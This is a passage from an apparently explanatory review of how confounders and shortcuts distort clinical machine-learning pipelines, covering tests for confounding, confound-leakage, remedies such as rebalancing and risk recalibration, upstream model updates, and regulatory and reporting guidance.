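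The cue can come from a person's surroundings rather than their biology. Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017), in *On the Analysis of Personalized Medication Response*, point out that someone who does the mPower walking task in a short room has to turn more often, which probably affects the acceleration data. Keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the train-test split prevents a model from benefiting from any of these cues during testing.

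### Testing predictions against a confounder

Stratifying is awkward if the confounder is continuous, like age, or has many values, like hospital. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposed two tests that need only each person's diagnosis Y, prediction f(Z) and confounder A, so the model doesn't have to be retrained.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
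|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Among people with the same diagnosis, f(Z) is unrelated to A | The predictions depend at least partly on the confounder |
| Full confounder test | Among people with the same value of A, f(Z) is unrelated to Y | The confounder alone does not explain the predictions |

A small p-value is therefore bad news in the partial test and good news in the full test.

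The partial test for age shuffles the ages many times, favouring shuffles that preserve the relation between age and diagnosis. If patients are older than controls in the study, they remain older in the shuffled data, but any further relation between age and the predictions disappears. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which age is at least as closely related to the predictions as in the real data.

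In simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. A non-significant result in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of confounding.

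Spisak also tested a model that predicted autism from brain scans of 866 people. Its predictions were more closely related to the imaging centre (R² = 0.169) than to the diagnosis (R² = 0.126). The partial test was clearly significant and remained so after a standard correction for differences between centres, so the test can also show when a correction has failed.

Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, used both tests on models that predicted seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring, from the brain scans of 28,088 UK Biobank participants. Age and sex influenced the best models for every trait except whether someone was a morning or evening person, according to the partial test, but they did not completely explain any of the models, according to the full test.

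These models passed the full test but were not useful. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.59, and models that used only age and sex did about as well for most traits. In a study this large, even a very weak relation to the target can be statistically significant.

### Confounders that track severity

These methods can also make a good model look biased. Suppose a hospital uses a bedside scanner for severely ill patients and a fixed scanner for patients with mild disease and controls. Using only signs of the disease, a model detects severe disease perfectly and mild disease with an AUROC of 0.70. If half of the patients with the disease are severely ill, the model's overall AUROC is 0.85. Among people scanned with the fixed scanner, it is only 0.70, and this drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model relies on the scanner type.

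Matching on the scanner would discard every severely ill patient, because no control had a bedside scan. The AUROC would fall to 0.70, as if matching had removed a shortcut. The partial test would also be significant, because patients with bedside scans have higher scores and a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't record that they are also more ill. Recording severity would help only if some equally ill patients had different kinds of scan.

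### Small strata and unrecorded ones

Stratifying by four age bands, two sexes and five hospitals produces 40 groups, many of them small. An AUROC of 0.70 from 10 patients and 10 controls has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.93. With 100 of each, the interval is 0.63 to 0.77. Chance may therefore produce a difference between two small strata or hide a real one.

Other groups are missing because nobody recorded the attributes that define them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for such groups while testing a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays (*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026). They tested the model on about a tenth of a collection of 223,228 images. A clustering program grouped the images by the model's predictions, its internal features, and embeddings from a general-purpose image network.

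The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the program found, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. One of the worst groups contained many images with pacemakers, which the usual records did not list. The researchers could identify the pacemakers only because other researchers had labelled them in 200 of the test images.

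In the most extreme group, the model flagged nearly everyone, so sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02. These two figures are limited evidence of a problem, because the program used the model's predictions to form the groups and could have produced such figures just by collecting images with high scores. The group's AUROC of 0.67 is better evidence, although AUROC also tends to be lower when a group's scores are all similar.

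Some differences in performance between groups remain unexplained. Two groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. The first value has a margin of error of 0.18, so the real difference could be small. Researchers can use low performance in a group to choose which images to examine, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut there, as the acne example showed.

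### People the upstream stage rejected

The strata may also be incomplete because an upstream quality filter has removed some people. In *Acoustic and Clinical Data Analysis of Vocal Recordings*, a study of COVID-19 detection from voice recordings, an automatic audio check left 166 of 322 people for training. A similar check removed about half of the test group, leaving 58 people. The test results describe only people whose recordings passed.

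Suppose a disease model detects 90% of the patients whose recordings pass a filter, but 40% of patients have recordings that fail. The pipeline then detects 54% of all patients. If recordings pass for 95% of young patients and 40% of old patients, the pipeline detects about 86% of the young and 36% of the old, even though the disease model's sensitivity is 90% in both groups. Developers should therefore report the rejection rate by diagnosis and confounder, and count rejected patients as undetected unless the clinic would repeat the recording.

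### Shortcuts that two sites share

External validation tests a model on data from another place or time. It can reveal a shortcut that exists only in the original study, such as noise from one device. It is much less useful if the new data contain the same shortcut.

The network's AUROC was 0.818 on COVID-19 recordings made after its training data, but it fell to 0.621 when Coppock and colleagues matched the later volunteers on age, gender and symptoms. The later volunteers had joined in the same way as the earlier ones, so symptoms still predicted infection, and the unmatched test looked like successful validation.

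Data from another research team may have the same problem. In an earlier collection of COVID-19 recordings by Han and colleagues, 84% of infected and 49% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that recognised only symptoms would have worked there too. Similarly, if two hospitals both use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable machines can pass a test at either one.

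A relation that holds everywhere the model is used is not a shortcut by the definition given at the start. But a relation could hold across studies and still fail in the clinic, because studies may resemble each other more than they resemble the clinic. Many studies compare people who have an obvious illness with healthy volunteers, while a screening programme has to find early disease among people of similar age, some of whom have other illnesses.

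A better external test uses a site where the confounder is related differently to the disease. If no such site exists, researchers can select people from their own test data to weaken or reverse the relation, as Bender and colleagues did with the two devices. A network that had learned to recognise the device did well until the researchers changed how many patients came from each device.

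## What reduces the dependence, and what can make it worse?

When a disease model depends on age or hospital, a common remedy is to add another stage to the pipeline. Confound regression fits a straight line that predicts each feature from the confounder, then passes on only what the line does not explain:

adjusted feature = feature − (a + b × confounder).

Developers estimate a and b from the training data and use the same values for new patients. The adjusted features have no linear relation to the confounder in the training data, but a nonlinear disease model can still rely on it.

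### How subtraction can add the confounder

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, tested an extreme case in which the confounder was the answer itself. Their first example used bank records to predict which customers would take out a term deposit. A decision tree with at most two yes-or-no splits in a row had an AUROC of 0.75 with the original features. The AUROC rose to 0.98 after they subtracted everything linearly related to the answer from the features, which should have made prediction harder. The features had barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

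The subtraction might have removed noise that was hiding real information, or it might have added the answer to the features. To find out which, the researchers shuffled every feature among the customers, which destroyed any real information. With the shuffled features, the AUROC was 0.52 before confound regression and 0.98 after it, so the subtraction must have added the answer. In the journal version, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) report 0.48 and 0.99.

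In a made-up speech example, software marks each recording 1 if it contains a long pause and 0 if it does not. Long pauses occur in 52% of people with depression and 48% of people without it. Confound regression for depression then subtracts 0.52 from the marks of people with depression and 0.48 from the marks of everyone else.

| | Long pause | No long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.48 | −0.52 |
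| No depression | 0.52 | −0.48 |

Both groups now have an average of 0, so a linear model finds no difference between them. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can use them to identify everyone with depression, even though the original feature revealed almost nothing about it. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the new stage receives the confounder as well as the feature.

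If long pauses were equally common in both groups, the regression would subtract the same number from everyone, which would not help distinguish the groups. Hamdan and colleagues simulated this case and found an AUROC of 0.5. Swapping just two people's values in each part of the data raised the AUROC to 1.0.

Continuous features can leak too if they are skewed or have outliers. A few extreme values can move a group's average, so subtracting it shifts everyone else in the group. Rounding also increases the risk, and many upstream models produce yes-or-no labels, step counts or whole minutes. Rounding concept scores to stop one kind of leakage may make confound regression more likely to cause another.

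In tests on ten public datasets, again with the answer as the confounder, confound regression improved the performance of random forests on seven, decision trees on eight and simple neural networks on seven. Logistic regression, which is linear, did worse after confound regression, as expected. A linear disease model, such as the Lasso regression in the Parkinson's studies, is therefore much less exposed to this problem. Simulated confounders whose correlation with the answer was only 0.2 to 0.8 also produced signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

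### A clinical example and the recommended checks

Hamdan and colleagues also tried to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech. A random forest using 6,016 features from 126 people reached an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC was 0.86 after they removed the effects of age, sex, education and depression score, and 0.91 when they removed only the effect of depression score.

After confound regression for depression, a random forest trained on shuffled speech features, which contain no information about ADHD, reached 0.84. A model trained on the part of the features that the regression subtracts also reached 0.84. That part is calculated from the depression score alone, so its result shows how well depression predicts ADHD in this dataset. The subtraction had apparently given the random forest nearly all the information about ADHD that the depression score contains. A clinic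 using the random forest might diagnose ADHD in people who are depressed.

Hamdan and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each confounder is related to the features and to the diagnosis. A strong relation to the diagnosis makes leakage more dangerous.
2. Compare performance with and without confound regression, and investigate any increase.
3. Repeat the regression with shuffled features, and test how well the subtracted part predicts the diagnosis.
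4. If leakage seems likely, consider another method.

The second test in step 3 provides weaker evidence than shuffling, because with a single confounder, the subtracted part predicts the diagnosis about as well as the confounder does, whether or not anything has leaked. Shuffling can also miss a leak. In one simulation, confound regression raised the share of variation explained from 0.29 to 0.42, although the feature and the outcome were related only through the confounder. Ordinary shuffling missed the leak, but shuffling among people with the same confounder value detected it. The researchers know of no procedure that can rule out leakage.

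Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond one dataset. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, models that predicted cognitive test results from the rhythm and melody of speech did slightly better after the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and education. The researchers attributed the improvement to leakage. In simulations with random forests, Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, found that adjusting for either the wrong variable or a true confounder could increase bias. They recommend measuring the bias that remains after adjusting for each set of variables, instead of adjusting for everything a study recorded.

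### Why new patients' data need adjusting too

*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) shows that matching or adjusting only the training data, as some developers do, is not enough to keep age from affecting predictions. Even if the model never learned to use age, its predictions also depend on the new patient's features, which still contain the effect of age.

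Suppose Parkinson's disease slows walking by 4 centimetres per second and old age slows it by 6. Developers train a model on patients and controls of the same ages, and it learns that slow walking is a sign of disease. The table shows how much slower the patients walk than the controls in three clinics.

| Old people among patients | Old people among controls | Gap in raw speed | Gap after adjusting for age |
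|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 cm/s | 4 cm/s |
| 50% | 50% | 4 cm/s | 4 cm/s |
| 20% | 80% | 0.4 cm/s | 4 cm/s |

Using raw speeds, the model does well in the first clinic and almost fails in the third. Adding 6 centimetres per second to every old person's speed, in both training and use, makes its performance stable, but the model then loses the benefit it got from age in the first clinic.

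Chaibub Neto and colleagues regress each feature on the confounder and the diagnosis together, then subtract only the confounder's estimated effect. Ordinary confound regression leaves out the diagnosis, so if people with the disease are older than those without it, the method attributes some of the disease's effect to age and removes that too. Adjusting a new patient's features requires a recorded age but not a diagnosis.

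The researchers tested this on features that a neural network had extracted from smartphone movement data to detect Parkinson's disease. They reversed the relation between age and diagnosis in one test set, and performance fell considerably less with their method than with matching, weighting or adjustment of the training data alone.

The method assumes that the effects of age and disease are the same everywhere and, in the form tested, that they add linearly. It still subtracts a number that depends on the confounder. The experiment used logistic regression as the disease model, but a decision tree might be able to use the same small traces that Hamdan and colleagues found.

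### Better training for the upstream model

If an upstream model makes more errors in one group, developers can try to correct it before training the disease model. The most direct way is to train the upstream model on representative people. For instance, the activity classifier of Albert and colleagues recognised far more of the patients' walking after it was trained on other patients.

When few such people are available, developers can use their data more often. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* tests this with a heart-outlining network trained on 4,221 White people and 15 Black people. Oversampling showed the network both groups equally often, so each Black participant's images appeared about 280 times as often as each White participant's. The paper also tests reweighing, which gives the smaller group's errors more weight, and Group DRO, which concentrates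 on whichever group has the larger errors. The table gives median Dice scores in UK Biobank.

| Training method | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Reweighing | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |

Oversampling almost closed the gap between Black and White participants and made the outlines only very slightly worse for White participants, while reweighing made them worse for both groups. Oversampling did not help among 84 people scanned at a London hospital. The ordinary network scored 0.886 for White people and 0.879 for Black people there, and oversampling changed these scores to 0.885 and 0.872.

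A remedy based on the cause of the errors worked better. Since the images differed between the groups mainly outside the heart, the researchers used one network to find the heart and crop the image, and a second to draw the outline. Scores at the London hospital rose for both groups, to 0.917 and 0.903 with cropping alone and to 0.928 and 0.920 with cropping and oversampling. None of these experiments included a disease model, so they do not show whether making the outlines more equally accurate across groups would reduce a shortcut.

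In their reconstruction study, Wohlrapp and colleagues found that reconstruction increased the gap in diagnostic error rates between women and men by a median of 24.1%. They retrained the reconstruction networks in two ways, leaving the diagnostic models unchanged. Sampling all demographic groups equally often reduced the increase to 10.6%, and penalising gaps in the diagnostic model's error rates reduced it to 7.6%.

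These remedies barely reduced diagnostic performance on chest X-rays. On brain scans, equal sampling reduced it by 2.0% and the penalty by 2.9%, and the effect on fairness in classification was inconsistent. Since most of the unfairness came from the diagnostic models, Wohlrapp and colleagues advise developers to correct those first. The penalty also lets the upstream network learn from diagnoses, so developers who later train a disease model on its output would need out-of-fold predictions.

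### Balancing the data or separating the features

Developers can instead change how the disease model learns. They can use matching, which discards people, or rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations of confounder and diagnosis until the two are unrelated. They can also divide a network's features into one part for the disease and another for the confounder.

Müller and Berens compared these approaches on chest X-rays. They selected training images so that 95% came from men with fluid around the lungs or women without it. Their network reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting fluid and two for predicting sex. Training minimised

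error in both predictions + λ × dependence between the two pairs of numbers.

A larger λ forces the pairs further apart. The study measured dependence in several ways, including distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent, and an estimate of their mutual information. It also tested adversarial training, in which one part of the network is trained to predict sex and the rest is trained to prevent this. In the table, the reversed test set contains mostly women with fluid and men without it.

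| Method | AUROC, sex and fluid unrelated | AUROC, relation reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
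| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing accounted for nearly all the improvement in AUROC. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to predict from the disease features, but the AUROC rose by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs.

The combination helped more on retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial image filter. With the relation reversed, the AUROC was 0.74 without a remedy, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both methods. On the X-rays, another measure of dependence lowered the AUROC to 0.74 when sex and fluid were unrelated.

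Rebalancing is a sensible first choice because it is fast and simple, but it can only repeat cases already in the study. If every patient came from one hospital and every control from another, there would be no rare combinations to repeat. Training on edited images can supply those combinations, if the edits leave the disease unchanged. Müller and Berens also warn that a model may switch to a different shortcut once developers remove the first.

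### Adjusting the predicted risk

Dividing a network's features requires retraining it, which hospitals cannot always do. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) correct the predicted risk instead. They studied pneumothorax detection in chest X-rays, where a chest drain shows that doctors have already treated the patient. In their training data, 75% of images with pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of images without it.

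If the two diagnoses are equally common, the risk of pneumothorax in such data is 75% with a drain and 25% without one. A well-calibrated model includes this difference in its predictions. The correction changes each prediction to what it would be if the disease were equally common in both groups:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the common rate) / (odds of disease in the patient's group).

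Suppose the model gives a patient with a drain a risk of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. With a common rate of 50%, the new odds are 3 × 1 / 3 = 1, a risk of 0.5. A patient without a drain who had a risk of 0.5 now has odds of 1 × 1 / (1/3) = 3, a risk of 0.75, and so ranks above the first patient. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group.

The evaluation used two AUROCs. The "aligned" AUROC compares diseased patients who have a drain to healthy people who don't, so the shortcut helps. The "misaligned" AUROC compares diseased patients without a drain to healthy people who have one. For an ordinary network trained on CheXpert images, the correction raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered the aligned one from 0.995 to 0.73.

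The score of 0.995 came mostly from recognising patients whom doctors had already treated, so the loss is less serious than it looks. The recovery to 0.73 also shows that the network's features still contained signs of disease, but each of the two test sets had only about 50 images, so 0.73 is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

The correction may go too far. With MedImageInsight, a pretrained network that the researchers left unchanged, the aligned AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 and the misaligned one rose from 0.64 to 0.89. The two values should be similar if the model had only stopped using drains. The model may now treat a drain as a sign of health, but the gap could also arise because an untreated pneumothorax may be larger and easier to detect.

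Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that reduces differences in average score between people with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, the aligned AUROC was 0.77 and the misaligned AUROC was 0.89. Applying both remedies was worse than applying one. With another pretrained network, MedSigLIP, the penalty alone gave an aligned AUROC of 0.68 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.86. Adding the correction changed the aligned AUROC to 0.58 and the misaligned AUROC to 0.91.

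### What each remedy needs to know

The choice of remedy also depends on what a clinic records. Every method in the table except cropping requires developers to have identified the confounder and recorded it for the training data.

| Remedy | Needed for training | Needed for each new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Confound regression | Confounder | Confounder |
| Adjustment by Chaibub Neto and colleagues | Confounder and diagnosis | Confounder |
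| Oversampling for the upstream model | Group membership | Nothing extra |
| Cropping | Where the misleading differences lie | Nothing extra |
| Penalty on a reconstruction network | Group membership, diagnosis and a working diagnostic model | Nothing extra |
| Rebalancing or separating features | Confounder and diagnosis | Nothing extra |
| Correcting the predicted risk | Confounder and diagnosis | Confounder |

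Age and sex are usually available for new patients, but a chest drain may not be recorded. Kina and Petersen lacked drain labels for most CheXpert images, so they trained a classifier to detect drains and kept only the images on which it was confident. A hospital that did the same for new patients would add another upstream model, whose errors could also differ between groups.

### When the upstream model changes

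Improving an upstream model can make the disease model fail. Suppose a walking detector finds 80% of everyone's walking, and the disease model flags anyone with fewer than 45 detected minutes. A patient who walks for 50 minutes has 40 detected minutes and is flagged. If an updated detector finds all the walking, the same patient has 50 detected minutes and is no longer flagged. This happens because the disease model's cutoff was fitted to the old detector's errors. No shortcut was involved, since the old detector missed the same share of everyone's walking.

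Retraining the disease model would fix this example, but it does not always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe "self-defeating improvements", in which a better upstream model makes the final predictions worse even after retraining. They divide the final model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = information lost upstream + limits of the downstream model's type + too little downstream training data.

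An upstream update can increase any of them:

- **Lost information.** Developers improve an upstream model on its own task, which may not require everything the disease model needs. If the old detector's errors revealed shuffling caused by the disease, correcting them removes that signal, and no amount of retraining on the new totals will restore it.
- **An unsuitable model type.** More accurate outputs may separate patients from controls along a curve, where the old ones separated them along a straight line. A linear disease model would then do worse.
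- **Too little data.** The new outputs may support a better but more complicated rule, which the disease model can't learn from the patients available.

If a disease model uses two upstream models, making one more like the other can also remove information that came only from their differences. Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements, where improving one model makes the whole system worse, in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. Their experiments were not medical, but more accurate lung outlines have similarly led to slightly worse predictions from chest X-rays.

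To trace such problems, developers need to record the version and settings of every stage with each prediction, including thresholds and quality filters. They also need a fixed set of raw recordings with known diagnoses, because stored upstream outputs cannot show what a new version would have produced. Before an update, they can use these recordings to:

1. Run the old and new upstream models and compare their outputs, errors and rejected cases by diagnosis and by confounder.
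2. Give the new outputs to the old disease model and count the changed predictions, separately for patients and controls.
3. Retrain the disease model and repeat the comparison, checking sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff as well as the AUROC.
4. Repeat the matched or stratified tests for known shortcuts, since an update can introduce a new one.

Developers should also check whether the new upstream model was trained on any of the test recordings. Such overlap is a particular risk with public datasets and models from outside companies.

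### Regulation and reporting

In the United States, manufacturers can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, the subject of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, but other changes may still require one. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the guidance also covers version control for the plans.

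A useful plan for a pipeline would cover updates to the upstream models and require tests of the final diagnosis. This is harder if another company supplies an upstream model, such as an online speech recogniser, and can change it without notice. The manufacturer could avoid unplanned changes by using a fixed version.

Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, should define their predictors, explain how and when they measured them, and describe how they prepared the data. For a predictor that comes from another model, such as daily walking time, a complete report would name the walking detector and its version, and give its error rates in patients and controls.

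PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction models, covers how researchers defined and assessed predictors. The same detector can find 90% of one person's walking and 60% of another's, and a reviewer who checks only that the same software measured everyone might miss this difference. Reviewers of a pipeline therefore need to ask whether the measurements were equally accurate for everyone, and whether the upstream model was trained on the same patients' diagnoses.
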